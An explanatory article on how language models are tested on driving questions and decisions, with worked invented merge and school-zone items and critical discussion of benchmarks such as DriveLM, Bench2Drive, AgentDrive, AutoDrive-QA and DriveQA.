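# Testing language models on driving questions and driving decisions

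## Driving decisions put as questions

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Since 2023, researchers have described traffic scenes to these models in words, or shown them in pictures or video, and asked what is happening, what the traffic rules require or what the driver should do next. The *ego vehicle* is the vehicle whose driver, either a person or software, has to decide. Many tests use *multiple-choice questions*, which offer a fixed set of options with one marked as correct. The wrong options are called *distractors*, and test writers try to make them plausible. The *answer key* is the set of answers that a test counts as correct, together with the procedure that produced them, such as asking a panel of drivers or recording what one driver did.

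Two invented items show the form.

In an invented merging example, the ego vehicle is on a motorway acceleration lane at 25 m/s, with 250 m of the lane left. A car in the target lane is 20 m behind at 30 m/s. Nothing else is near. What should the ego vehicle do?

- A. Merge now.
- B. Accelerate and merge ahead.
- C. Decelerate and merge behind.
- D. Stop at the end of the lane.

*The school zone (invented).* The ego vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h. The 30 km/h school limit is active, and a child stands on the kerb 25 m ahead. What should the ego vehicle do?

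- A. Keep speed.
- B. Decelerate to 30 km/h.
- C. Stop at once.
- D. Sound the horn and continue.

In the merge, the car behind gains 5 m every second, so if the ego vehicle pulled across and held its speed, the 20 m gap would close in 4 seconds. This is the *time to collision*, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. *Headway* is the distance or time between a vehicle and the one ahead of it, whatever their relative speed. Just after the merge, the car behind would have a headway of 20 m, or two thirds of a second at its own speed. The ego vehicle has some time to wait before merging, since it takes 10 seconds to cover 250 m at 25 m/s. There is less time in the school zone, where the ego vehicle, at 50 km/h (about 14 m/s), draws level with the child in 1.8 seconds. Neither item has an answer key yet, and sensible drivers could disagree over B and C in both.

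### Where a language model enters

Conventional driving software splits driving into stages. Perception turns data from cameras and other sensors into a description of what is around the ego vehicle and where. Prediction estimates what other road users will do over the next few seconds. Planning then chooses a path for the ego vehicle, and a controller converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. In the merge, perception would supply the 20 m and the 30 m/s, prediction would supply the guess that the other car will hold its lane and speed, and planning would determine which car goes first.

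Much of the appeal of separate stages is that engineers can develop and tune each one on its own. But in their survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write that hand-made interfaces and rules often fail in rare situations, and that errors grow as they pass from one stage to the next. For example, if perception places the car behind at 35 m instead of 20 m, planning will calculate a time to collision of 7 seconds, which is wrong because the distance is wrong, even though the calculation is correct. A single neural network can instead map camera images directly to a path or to steering commands. This removes the interfaces, but Hu and colleagues describe such networks as opaque, fragile in scenes that were rare in their training data, and unable to take instructions in ordinary language.

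Language models appealed to researchers partly because they might bring common sense to rare driving scenes. The standard example, from *Drive Like a Human* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is a pickup truck carrying traffic cones. A system that has learned to brake for cones may brake for these, although they are only cargo. The researchers used one model to describe two photographs in words, then gave the descriptions to GPT-3.5, a text-only model from OpenAI. When the cones were on the truck bed, GPT-3.5 saw no need to slow down. When more cones were scattered on the road, it advised slowing down and keeping a distance. A test on two photographs proves very little, but it shows the kind of judgment researchers hoped language models would bring to driving.

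A language model can have a smaller or larger role in driving software. In the smallest role, it only answers questions about the scene for a passenger or an engineer. A model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text is a *vision-language model*. It may also name an action, such as "decelerate", and leave other software to carry it out. Hu and colleagues call this a dual system, in which the language model reasons slowly while a planner works fast and enforces the physical limits. A *vision-language-action model* also outputs a driving action itself, usually a planned path with speeds. The path is often a series of waypoints, which are positions the vehicle should reach at set moments, but some models output steering, throttle and brake values instead.

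In *DriveLM*, Sima, Renz and colleagues (2023) used questions to cover the whole sequence from perception to motion. For a single camera frame, they arranged questions and answers in a graph, so that earlier answers become context for later questions. The perception questions ask for the key objects, the prediction questions ask what those objects may do, and the planning questions ask which actions would be safe. A behaviour question follows, answered with one of five speed categories and one of five steering categories, and the final step gives the motion as waypoints. Sima and colleagues computed the behaviour answer, which links language to movement, from the ego vehicle's future path by averaging the displacement between successive waypoints and sorting the result into bins. A merge and an ordinary bend can therefore fall into the same bin. They describe the scheme as a simple starting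 point to which lane changes and overtaking could be added.

### Open loop, closed loop and Bench2Drive

Question tests are *open-loop tests*, meaning that the scene is recorded or fixed and the model's output does not change what happens next. Tests that compare a planned path with a recorded one are also open-loop. In a *closed-loop test*, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions affect what happens next. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call closed-loop simulation the gold standard for judging driving competence, but note that it takes hours of computing for each model, gives results that vary from run to run, and requires complicated software. Open-loop tests are much faster and almost perfectly repeatable, which largely explains why there are so many of them.

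Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Bench2Drive*, supplied a closed-loop test on which many recent driving models report results. It runs in the CARLA driving simulator and consists of 220 short routes, five for each of 44 types of situation. Its *success rate* is the share of routes that the model completes within the time limit and without an infraction, except that, as *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) sets out the official criterion, driving below the minimum speed does not spoil a success. The *driving score* gives partial credit:

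driving score = (1/n) · Σᵢ (RCᵢ · Πⱼ pᵢⱼ)

Here n is the number of routes, RCᵢ is the percentage of route i that the model completed, and pᵢⱼ is the penalty factor for the j-th infraction on that route. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the route's score by 0.50, hitting a vehicle by 0.60 and running a red light by 0.70. A model that completes 90% of a route without an infraction gets 90 points. Running one red light lowers the score to 63, and running a second lowers it to 44.1.

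A model can get a high driving score and still fail many routes. Among the published results that Wang and colleagues gathered in May 2026, the highest driving score was 89.15, for a planner named SparseDriveV2, but its success rate was 70%. If every successful route earned the full 100 points, the failed ones must have averaged about 64, which is roughly the score for completing a route but hitting one car or running one red light.

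Comparisons across papers need some care because papers use two scoring protocols. Under the older CARLA rules, each spell of driving too slowly multiplies the score by 0.70. Bench2Drive's protocol moves slowness into a separate efficiency measure and relaxes the time limit. Wang and colleagues cite the planner Hydra-NeXt, which scores 65.89 under the older rules and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's.

The routes are about 150 m long, shorter than the acceleration lane in the merge item, and each contains one dangerous situation. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) adds that models train in some of the same simulated towns, so a good result shows that a model can drive in familiar places more than that it can drive in new ones. *Bench2Drive-Plan* compared planners and found that merging into slow traffic and handling motorway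 cut-ins were among the easier situations, while accident sites, junctions without signals and yielding to emergency vehicles remained hard for most planners. Each situation has only five routes, though, so a single route changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

### From a motorway simulator to models that plan

The early experiments used text alone. In HighwayEnv, a simple motorway simulator, the driver picks one of five actions: keep speed and lane, go faster, go slower, move left or move right. In *ADRD* (2025), which uses the same actions, the driver chooses once a second and has five speed levels from 20 to 40 m/s. The task is close to a multiple-choice question asked repeatedly. Fu and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5, with no driving-specific training, passed more than 60% of its runs in HighwayEnv. Two months later, *DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023), by several of the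 same researchers, reported that a language model without worked examples completed no runs, and that its median run ended before the fifth of 30 steps. With 40 stored cases to consult, the medians rose above 25 steps. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that the model in the first experiment had software tools that flagged which actions risked a collision. Meanwhile, other groups were writing questions about recorded drives. *NuScenes-QA* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2023) generated some 460,000 question-answer pairs from 66 templates and the existing object labels of nuScenes, a public collection of drives. The questions cover which objects are present, how many there are and what state they are in, but not what the driver should do. DriveLM added questions about planning, and *LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), from the British company Wayve, added free-form questions about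 what the driver should do and why, based on four-second clips. A small trained classifier rated 59.6% of the test answers from GPT-4V, a leading model that year, as truthful, compared with 96.6% of people's answers.

By 2025 and 2026 much of the work had moved to models that reason first and then plan a path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the chip company NVIDIA, counts 130 methods with an identifiable reasoning step between what the vehicle observes and what it does, and finds that growth sped up after 2025. Language is still the most common form for that step, though some models now reason in predicted images or internal states that people cannot read. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) is typical of what these projects attempt. One vision-language model answers driving questions, and an attached planner uses its internal representations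 to draw a path of 50 waypoints over the next 5 seconds. General-purpose models that were not built for driving have also been tested on a real car. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had four of them steer a Toyota Corolla round a 127 m course of cones at low speed, with up to three attempts each. The car kept moving while the model was reasoning. GPT-6 Astra reached the finish on its second attempt, 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command, compared with the well under a minute that the researchers say a sixteen-year-old needs. None of the other three models got past 45% of the course.

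### What the questions are for

The most obvious use of driving questions is to test models. Developers can compare models cheaply before any of them controls a vehicle, and the questions can cover scenes that nobody would stage on a road, such as a child stepping off a kerb.

Developers also train models on this kind of material. Sima and colleagues ran a rule-based driver on routes in CARLA and turned its decisions into 1.6 million question-answer pairs without human labour. When they trained a model on different parts of their data, the questions about prediction and planning helped the final driving decision most. The Qwen team cautions that text answers don't directly constrain depth or three-dimensional layout, so a model trained only on them can describe a scene fluently and still be imprecise about where things are. That imprecision matters in the merge, where "a faster car is approaching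 from behind" is equally true at 20 m and at 60 m. Training also makes test results harder to interpret, because a model trained on thousands of questions from the same templates may have learned the templates as well as how traffic behaves.

In a third use, the model's answer helps control the vehicle. In *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026), the model chooses among four decisions (stop, slow down, keep speed, accelerate) and attaches a number, which is a stopping distance for "stop" and a target speed for the others. Option B in the school zone would become "slow down" with a target of 8.3 m/s. The system first uses facts from perception to remove options that the scene does not allow, such as "keep speed" and "accelerate" when a red light's stop line is in reach. A planner then draws a path to match the decision. Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier designs either produced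 the decision and the path side by side with nothing to connect them, or used the decision only to pick one of several similar paths. Training can bring the two into agreement, as it did with Alpamayo-R1, whose developers rewarded agreement between reasoning and action. Zhang and colleagues also train for agreement, but concede that their planner does not guarantee it. On Bench2Drive, their model reached a driving score of 78.50 and a success rate of 55.91%.

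Inferring a safe manoeuvre from a right answer takes several steps, and each can fail separately. Suppose a model chooses C in the merge and the answer key agrees. The key may be wrong, or may record one driver's habit where two actions were acceptable. Even if the key is right, the model may have reached C without using the 20 m and the 30 m/s. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports that "going straight" made up about 78.6% of the correct answers to DriveLM's questions about the ego vehicle's next movement, so a model could do well on those questions without looking at the scene. A model that did use the distance and speed in the merge should change its answer when they change, for example when the other car is 150 m back.

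The vehicle then has to act on the answer. Tang and colleagues warn that a model can describe a scene correctly and still output a poor path, particularly when a separate planner produced the path and the description only justifies it afterwards. The vehicle also has to act in time, and a 4-second gap leaves little room for a long chain of reasoning. Each action changes what the vehicle sees next, so a small error at the start of the merge can grow over the next few seconds. Ramabadran and colleagues report that two of the four models in the Corolla diagnosed their own mistakes accurately after a failed attempt but then drove much as before. Even a model that does all of this well has done it only on the scenes in the test. Its percentage of right answers can predict how a car will behave only if those scenes resemble the ones on the road, in kind and in proportion.

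## How a scene is turned into a question with answer options

A person can write an item like the merge in a few minutes, but large tests contain thousands of items, so developers often have language models write them. For *AgentDrive*, Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026) used language models to generate 300,000 driving scenarios, ran them in a simulator, and produced 100,000 multiple-choice questions, called AgentDrive-MCQ. The questions are all text, with no pictures. Each scenario used has five questions, so about 20,000 of the 300,000 scenarios must have supplied the questions.

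### From seven axes to a simulated scene

A scenario begins as one value on each of seven axes:

s = (t, b, e, r, o, d, q)

The letters stand for the rows of the table below, in order. The last column shows where the merge would fit.

| Axis | Some values in AgentDrive | The merge |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario type | lane change, icy bridge, jaywalking pedestrian | high-speed motorway merge |
| Driver behaviour | calm, aggressive, distracted, impaired | rule-following |
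| Environment | clear day, foggy night, hailstorm | clear day |
| Road layout | motorway, roundabout, tunnel, mountain pass | motorway with acceleration lane |
| Objective | merge smoothly, overtake safely, obey a red light | merge smoothly |
| Difficulty | easy, medium, hard | easy |
| Traffic density | low, medium, high | low |

Any value on one axis can combine with any value on another, and Ferrag and colleagues sample scenarios with the aim of spreading them evenly along each axis. Each difficulty level has about a third of the scenarios, but most scenarios take place by day, in clear weather and with good visibility.

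Each difficulty level has a suggested minimum time to collision and maximum acceleration: 4.0 seconds and 2.5 m/s² for an easy scenario, 2.5 seconds and 4.0 m/s² for a medium one, and 1.5 seconds and 6.0 m/s² for a hard one. These limits are hints for the language model that writes the scenario, not a proposed definition of safe driving.

The language model receives the seven values in words, along with the two limits, and must return a single JSON object. JSON is a plain-text format that stores each value in a named field so that other software can read it. For the merge, the fields would hold the number of lanes, the speed limit, the ego vehicle's starting position and speed, and a list of other vehicles with their lanes, positions and speeds. The 20 m gap would become two positions, say 100 m and 80 m along the road. A program then checks that all the fields are present and within their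 permitted ranges, and repairs any faulty object or tries again. The speed limit must be between 60 and 140 km/h, so AgentDrive cannot include the school zone, where the limit is 30 km/h.

Valid scenarios run in HighwayEnv, the simple motorway simulator of the early experiments, and a program labels each run. A run is "unsafe" if the ego vehicle crashes, crosses a red light or comes within 0.5 seconds of a collision. It is a "safe goal" if the ego vehicle stops at a red light and later crosses on green, and a "safe stop" if it stops at the light and stays there. Every other run is "inefficient". Taken literally, these rules would label a faultless motorway merge inefficient, because there is no traffic light to stop at. The formula for time to collision also covers only a slower vehicle ahead of the ego vehicle, while in the merge the danger comes from behind. The labels would therefore be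 little help in checking the answer to a merge question. The published procedure for writing questions starts from the scenario's JSON and uses neither the labels nor the simulated run.

### Five questions from one description

A language model first turns the JSON into a description of 10 to 12 sentences, in plain text and with units, covering the road, the conditions, any signals and what the vehicles are doing. From this description it writes five questions, one of each type:

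- Physics questions need a calculation, such as a stopping distance or a time to collision.
- Policy questions concern traffic rules and defensive driving.
- Hybrid questions combine a calculation with a safety margin taken from a rule.
- Scenario questions are about the main risk or priority, and the options are mostly in words.
- Comparative questions offer several manoeuvres, of which one is the safest.

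For each question, the model also writes four options, marks one as correct and adds a short rationale. A program then checks that the question has at most 25 words, that the four options differ and are labeled A to D, and that the rationale isn't empty. Physics and hybrid items must have numbers in both the question and the options, and comparative items must have at least two options that are actions. If an item fails, the model tries again with a hint about what went wrong.

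All of these checks concern form, so an item would pass even if the model divided 20 m by 5 m/s, got 8 seconds and marked that option as correct. Ferrag and colleagues mention a further cross-check for "consistency and correctness", but they don't describe how it works or report how many errors it found. People can check the answers instead, but this takes more work. For *Drive-P2D*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two experienced drivers independently label each of the 6,650 questions, with a third person to settle disagreements. AgentDrive has about fifteen times as many questions.

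### The merge as a physics item and as a policy item

The merge example can be written in AgentDrive's physics format, which requires numbers in the options. The ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s with 250 m of acceleration lane left, and a car in the target lane is 20 m behind it at 30 m/s.

- A. Merge now at 25 m/s.
- B. Accelerate to 30 m/s and merge ahead.
- C. Decelerate to 20 m/s and merge behind.
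- D. Stop after 250 m.

Two invented questions go with these options. The physics question is "Which is the quickest merge with a time to collision of at least 4.0 s on entry and acceleration within 2.5 m/s²?" The policy question is "Which option gives priority to traffic already on the motorway and leaves a two-second gap?"

Option A's time to collision of 4 seconds just meets AgentDrive's limit for an easy scenario. The driver behind would need to brake only very gently, at about 0.6 m/s², to lose 5 m/s within 20 m. But that driver would have a headway of only 0.67 seconds, and a two-second gap would be 60 m.

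In option B, gaining 5 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds. The car behind is on average 2.5 m/s faster during that time, so it closes 6.25 m and ends up about 14 m behind. The time to collision never falls below 4 seconds, because the speed difference shrinks proportionally faster than the gap does, but the headway falls to 0.46 seconds. B is therefore better than A on time to collision, even though its final headway is shorter than A's at the moment of merging.

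In option C, the ego vehicle first brakes at 2.5 m/s² for 2 seconds, which uses 45 m of the lane. The other car covers 60 m in that time and is then 5 m behind. It is now 10 m/s faster, so it draws level half a second later. After another 4 seconds it is 40 m ahead, which is a two-second gap at the ego vehicle's speed of 20 m/s. By then the ego vehicle has used 45 + 4.5 × 20 = 135 m of the lane. (This treats both cars as points, and allowing for their lengths adds about 18 m.) In the remaining 115 m it can accelerate at 2 m/s² to about 29 m/s, and it would reach the end of the lane with a gap of slightly over two seconds.

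So the key to the physics question is A. All of the first three options stay within the limits, and A is the quickest.

The policy question is judged against the Highway Code because the scene is on a British motorway. The section *Motorways (253 to 274)* directs joining drivers to give priority to traffic already on the motorway and to match its speed. It also forbids stopping on a slip road except in an emergency or on instruction, which rules out D. The two-second gap comes from *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, which also says that a driver changing lane should not force another road user to change course or speed. Option A breaks that rule, however gently the other driver has to brake. Option B matches the speed but leaves too small a gap, and the ego vehicle can't legally widen it in time. Even at the limit of 112 km/h, or about 31 m/s, the ego vehicle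 would draw away at only about 1 m/s, with about 6 seconds of lane left. The correct answer to the policy question is therefore C.

Both items have the same scene and the same four actions, but a model that answered C to the physics question would lose a point for what is arguably the better driving. The label "physics" doesn't determine the answer either, because a different physics question can count against A. AgentDrive's physics items use quantities that include reaction times and the braking of both vehicles. Suppose the question is whether the car behind could stop if the ego vehicle merged and then braked at 6 m/s². The ego vehicle would stop in 52 m. The other driver, braking equally hard after a reaction time of one second, would need 105 m, so the gap would have to be 53 m, but it is 20 m.

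*UN Regulation No. 157* (2022), which in this version covers automated lane-keeping systems only up to 60 km/h, has separate rules for following distance and time to collision. At 60 km/h, the system must normally stay 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 m, behind the vehicle ahead. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a crash if the time to collision is longer than v/12 + 0.35 seconds, where v is the difference in speed in m/s. For a difference of 5 m/s, that is about 0.77 seconds. The following distance describes ordinary driving, while the cut-in threshold marks where a crash may become unavoidable, so a test item that uses one in place of the other will have the wrong answer key.

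The options also leave out what many drivers would probably do, which is to hold 25 m/s or perhaps slow down slightly. A driver who held 25 m/s would see the other car pass after 4 seconds and could merge at the end of the lane with a headway of 1.2 seconds.

An item also fixes what the other driver will do, in this case that they will keep to 30 m/s. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) uses a merging task without that assumption. In the original experiment, two people approached a merge point with no assigned right of way. Each controlled only their own acceleration, and they had to work out through their movements who would go first. The researchers then gave control to two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. No rule determines the answer to a policy question about that scene, and "merge behind" is right only if the other car doesn't also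 slow down.

### What fifty models scored

Ferrag and colleagues tested 50 language models, all released in 2025 or earlier. The table shows the three with the highest overall scores and four others that help interpret the results. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Physics | Policy | Hybrid | Scenario | Comparative | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o | 55 | 100 | 72.5 | 95 | 90 | 82.5 |
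| GPT-5 Chat | 50 | 100 | 70 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 81 |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.5 | 87.5 | 60 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 81 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 47.5 | 92.5 | 45 | 97.5 | 95 | 75.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 85 | 0 | 95 | 75 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.5 | 10 | 20 | 90 | 62.5 | 42 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 22.5 | 11.5 |

The researchers conclude that the best models have mastered policy but lack "numerical grounding". GPT-5 Chat, for example, answered every policy question correctly but got half of the physics questions wrong. The researchers also report that even strong models often overestimate or underestimate stopping distances.

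The limit on answer length may also explain at least part of this. The test cut off every answer after 16 tokens (the word fragments in which a language model writes), or about a dozen English words. That is enough for "C" but not for the working of option C above, so models that reason in text before answering would often have been cut off before they named a letter. Ferrag and colleagues don't discuss this, but the scores fit it well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 95% of the scenario questions right and none of the physics or hybrid ones. Ignorance of physics can't explain the zero, because a model that guessed on 40 questions would get none right only about once in 100,000 tries. Most likely the model began to calculate and reached the limit before it gave an answer. GPT-OSS-120B, which reasons before every answer, did worse than guessing on all five question types.

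The cap did not affect all reasoning models equally, since Phi 4 Reasoning Plus reached 75.5%. This may be due to how each model was set up to return its reasoning. Even when a model did name a letter, its physics score measures how well it can calculate without writing anything down. Drive-P2D avoids this problem by having the model reason inside one pair of markers and then answer inside another. It scores only the answer and leaves the reasoning available for studying mistakes.

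The test also seems to have fewer questions than the 2,000 samples the paper reports. Every score for a question type is a multiple of 2.5 points, which is what 40 questions per type would produce. With 400 per type, scores would move in steps of 0.25 points. The figure of 2,000 may count answers, since 40 questions put to 50 models would produce that many. If there were 40 questions per type, GPT-5 Chat's 50% in physics has a margin of error of about 15 points in either direction, and it trails ChatGPT 4o overall by three questions out of 200.

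Since language models wrote the questions and also decided the answers, a high score partly measures agreement with those models. Apart from the first place of ChatGPT 4o, the ranking doesn't suggest that models did better on a test they helped write. GPT-4o was one of the models that wrote the questions, and its November 2024 version scored 75%. DeepSeek V3.1 was another, and a version of it scored 68.5%. A more basic problem is that if these models make the same mistake about stopping distances, the answer key will contain it, and a model that calculates correctly will lose points.

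Ferrag and colleagues write that the correct answers are also "consistently aligned with safe driving strategies". This is reasonable for a driving test, but it means that a model might do well by picking whichever option sounds most careful. In the merge's policy item, a model could choose C because it contains the word "decelerate", without using any of the distances or speeds. Ferrag and colleagues did not report a score for always choosing the most cautious option, so the size of the effect is unknown, but two patterns suggest that it could be considerable. First, Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, got 72.5% of the scenario questions right and only 30% of the physics questions. Second, several strong models did better on hybrid questions than on physics questions, although a hybrid question needs both a calculation and a margin. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 65% on hybrid questions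 and 32.5% on physics questions. One possible reason is that the margin makes the correct distance larger, so a model that favours large numbers is more likely to be right.

Llama 3.1 8B got only 10% of the policy questions right, well below chance. Caution can't fully explain this, since Ferrag and colleagues say that such small models often chose aggressive or unsafe actions. The order of the options may also have contributed, because weak models tend to favour particular letters and the published checks do not include shuffling the options.

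Finally, the researchers average the policy and scenario scores into a "Safety Compliance Rate", on which GPT-5 Chat scores about 96%. The rate is the share of correct answers to what were probably 80 written questions, and no vehicle moved in this part of the test.

### Writing wrong options

In AgentDrive, one model writes the question, the right answer and the distractors together. Khalili and Smyth (2025), in *AutoDrive-QA*, start instead from questions that already have answers. They turned open questions from DriveLM, LingoQA and NuScenes-QA into 5,125 multiple-choice questions, about half of them on perception and a quarter each on prediction and planning. They did this because free-form answers need a person or another model to judge them, and a judging model's verdicts can change with small changes in its instructions. A program can score multiple-choice answers just by comparing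 letters.

A language model receives the original question and answer, which stay unchanged, and writes plausible wrong answers, called distractors, guided by five categories of error. Another step removes distractors that are irrelevant, redundant, obviously wrong or accidentally right, and improves the rest. The program then shuffles the four options. The following invented examples show distractors that the categories might produce for the merge, where the original answer is "slow down and move in behind the car".

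| Category | The error behind it | Distractor for the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Driving domain misconception | a wrong idea of the rules or of road objects | Merge now, since motorway traffic must give way. |
| Logical inconsistency | cause and effect don't connect | Merge now, since a faster car will soon fall behind. |
| Misinterpreted sensor input | misreading what the sensors show | Merge now, since the target lane is empty. |
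| Computational oversight | a slip in distance, speed or time | Brake hard, since the car will arrive in 0.67 s. |
| Question ambiguity | another reading of the question | Stay in the acceleration lane for now. |

The fourth distractor comes from dividing the gap by the other car's speed instead of the speed difference. A physics item could use the same mistake, with 0.67 seconds as a wrong option alongside the correct 4 seconds. The last distractor is risky because it relies on ambiguity, and such distractors can easily also be correct. In this case, a driver who means to let the other car pass does stay in the acceleration lane for now.

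To see whether the categories made the questions harder, Khalili and Smyth tested one model, Qwen2-VL-7B, on the same kinds of question with different distractors. With naive distractors, it scored 58.4% on perception, 49.0% on prediction and 51.0% on planning. With distractors from all five categories, it scored 51.6%, 39.7% and 43.5%. The model was the same in both cases, so about 7 to 9 points of the higher scores came from wrong options that were easy to eliminate.

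Distractors from a single category worked less reliably. Those based on misread sensor input lowered the prediction score by 8 points but raised the planning score by nearly 9, to 59.7%. Perhaps a wrong claim about what is in the picture is easier to spot when the other options are about what to do. Distractors based on faulty logic made almost no difference to prediction or planning.

The answer keys seem sound, because human experts who answered 200 of the questions got nearly all of the perception items and more than 95% of the others right. GPT-4V, the best of the three models in the paper, scored far lower, at 69.6% overall. The absolute scores need some caution, though, because Qwen2-VL-7B scored 17 to 21 points higher in this comparison than it had with the full set of distractors in the earlier experiment, and Khalili and Smyth don't explain the difference.

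When it is known how each distractor was made, a model's wrong answers can also show what kind of mistake it makes. When models got planning questions wrong, 49% of their choices were distractors with faulty logic, compared with 38% in perception and 22% in prediction. Khalili and Smyth conclude that poor reasoning is the main weakness in planning. Their evidence would be stronger if they had also reported how many distractors of each type the questions contained, since models may choose one type more often because there are more of them.

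A later version of *AutoDrive-QA*, from the end of 2025, reports that training a small model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on such questions raised its accuracy by about six percentage points. As with questions built from templates, part of the gain may come from familiarity, in this case with how the distractors are worded.

### What a description gives away

AutoDrive-QA's questions come with camera images, while AgentDrive's come with a description that already contains much of what a model would otherwise have to work out from images. The merge item, for example, gives the other car's distance and speed. With cameras, a model would have to find the car in a rear view, place it in the right lane, estimate its distance, and compare several frames to get its speed. An error in any of these steps would carry through to the time to collision.

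The writer of a description also chooses which details to include. A driver on a slip road sees signs, barriers, lorries on the far carriageway and perhaps rain on the mirror. The text mentions only one car, so the model can infer that the car matters. "Nothing else is near" gives the model even more information, because a camera can show an empty stretch of road but not that there is nothing behind the lorry at its edge. In a school-zone description, a sentence about the child on the kerb would remove the difficulty of the real situation, which is noticing the child.

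Drive-P2D's results suggest how much a description of the scene may help a model. Its questions use front-facing photographs from three public driving datasets. GPT-4.1 chose the best action in 57% of cases, compared with 90% on AgentDrive's comparative questions, which also involve choosing among manoeuvres. The tests also differ in their questions and answer keys, so the gap can't be attributed to vision alone. But some of Drive-P2D's tasks are ones that a description would already have done for the model. Asked which object in the image most affected the decision, GPT-4.1 was right 67% of the time. On questions about special factors in the scene, such as roadworks or an accident, it scored 46%, and no other model tested did better.

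Even with the facts supplied, a model has to work out what each action would lead to. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) tested this in a simulated merge, where the models' choices moved the cars. An agent from an earlier system, KoMA, which reasons over a text description of the scene, collided in 33.7% of its runs. A system that also received a forecast of what would follow from each option collided in 0.7%. The form of the text mattered even with the same decision-maker, as the model called Jev succeeded in 60% of the scenes with KoMA's description and in at least 92% with the forecasts. A test item that includes a sentence such as "merging now would force the car behind to brake" therefore gives the model the consequence it was supposed to work out.

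## Tests of traffic rules, right of way and school zones

GPT-5 Chat made no mistakes on AgentDrive's policy questions, but language models had written both the questions and the answers. Several research groups have adapted the official examination for learner drivers to test language models. Pei, Wu and colleagues started from the British theory test in *Methodology and Benchmark for Automated Driving Theory Test of Large Language Models*. Learners have 57 minutes to answer 50 multiple-choice questions and must get at least 43 (86%) right. They must also pass a hazard perception test, in which they watch 14 one-minute clips filmed from a driver's or rider's viewpoint and click when a hazard begins to develop.

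Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*, built a test called DriveQA from the official driver's handbooks of all 50 American states and Washington, DC. One part uses text and the other uses pictures.

### Rules in words and rules in pictures

The text part of DriveQA has 26,000 questions of 19 types. GPT-4o wrote them with the handbooks as context, and people then checked them against the handbooks and removed the ambiguous ones. The table shows the three types that were hardest for models and the average for all 19. "Open book" means the model reasoned step by step and received relevant handbook passages with each question.

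| Model | Speed and distance limits | Parking | Intersections | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, question only | 57.9 | 54.5 | 58.4 | 71.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B, open book | 64.9 | 68.3 | 77.9 | 76.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B, open book, after training on DriveQA | 72.3 | 88.1 | 91.2 | 87.3 |
| GPT-4o, open book | 76.7 | 93.8 | 97.3 | 92.0 |

GPT-4o missed almost a quarter of the questions about limits, even though it could consult the handbooks and had written the questions itself. Wei and colleagues attribute this to weak numerical reasoning. But memory may matter as much, because answering a question about the legal alcohol limit requires remembering a number and involves no arithmetic. The limits also vary much more between states than the rules about who goes first (the blood-alcohol limit is 0.05% in Utah and 0.08% everywhere else). That would also explain why training helped Gemma-2 far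 more with intersections and parking than with limits.

For the picture part, the researchers added models of 220 American road signs to CARLA, the simulator that Bench2Drive also uses. They took pictures of the signs from different distances and angles, at various times of day and in varied weather. For right of way, they placed cars of different colours on the arms of a junction so that questions could refer to each car by colour. The simulator records the viewpoint, distance and type of sign for every picture, so researchers can compare scores under one condition at a time.

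GPT-4o recognised about 94% of the signs but did much worse at junctions. With a forward-facing view, it correctly answered 50.5% of the questions about crossroads and 55.1% of those about T-junctions. With a view from above, it scored 59.1% and 60.4%. The rules are the same from either view, so some of the difficulty must lie in working out where each road user is. Its 97% score on the text questions about intersections also suggests this, although it had the handbook passages to help it and some of those questions were about choosing a lane.

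The 94% score for signs also depends on which wrong options were offered. When the researchers took all the options from the same category of sign, so that a number had only other numbers as alternatives, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.1% to 79.4%. A driver in a school zone has to make this harder distinction, because they are more likely to mistake a 30 sign for a 50 sign than for a deer warning. Four small open models recognised at most about 5% of playground signs before training, and between 68% and 88% afterwards. On 1,303 real street photographs, GPT-4o scored 84.7%.

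*Beyond Scene Priors* (2026) uses 17,375 of DriveQA's sign questions to test whether a model trained on a different set of traffic questions can answer questions about signs it was not trained on.

The British questions show a similar gap between scores on text-only questions and on those with pictures. Pei and colleagues collected 726 practice questions that closely resemble the official ones, 617 in text alone and 109 with a picture. One picture shows a cyclist approaching a roundabout in the left lane while signalling right, and the question is why the cyclist is keeping left. The answer is that cyclists are slower and more vulnerable. GPT-4o answered 96.6% of the text questions correctly and 79.8% of those with pictures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also from 2024, scored 93.4% and 77.1%.

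Whether Claude passed depends on how its text and picture scores are combined. The researchers gave text and pictures equal weight, which puts GPT-4o at 88.2% and Claude at 85.2%, just below the pass mark. They therefore report in the abstract that only GPT-4o passed, but they write in the introduction that Claude did too. If every question counts equally, GPT-4o scores 94.1% and Claude 90.9%, and both pass. Claude should pass any paper with pictures in fewer than about 45% of its questions. GPT-4o's pass is more secure, since it also scored 98% and 96% on two official practice papers.

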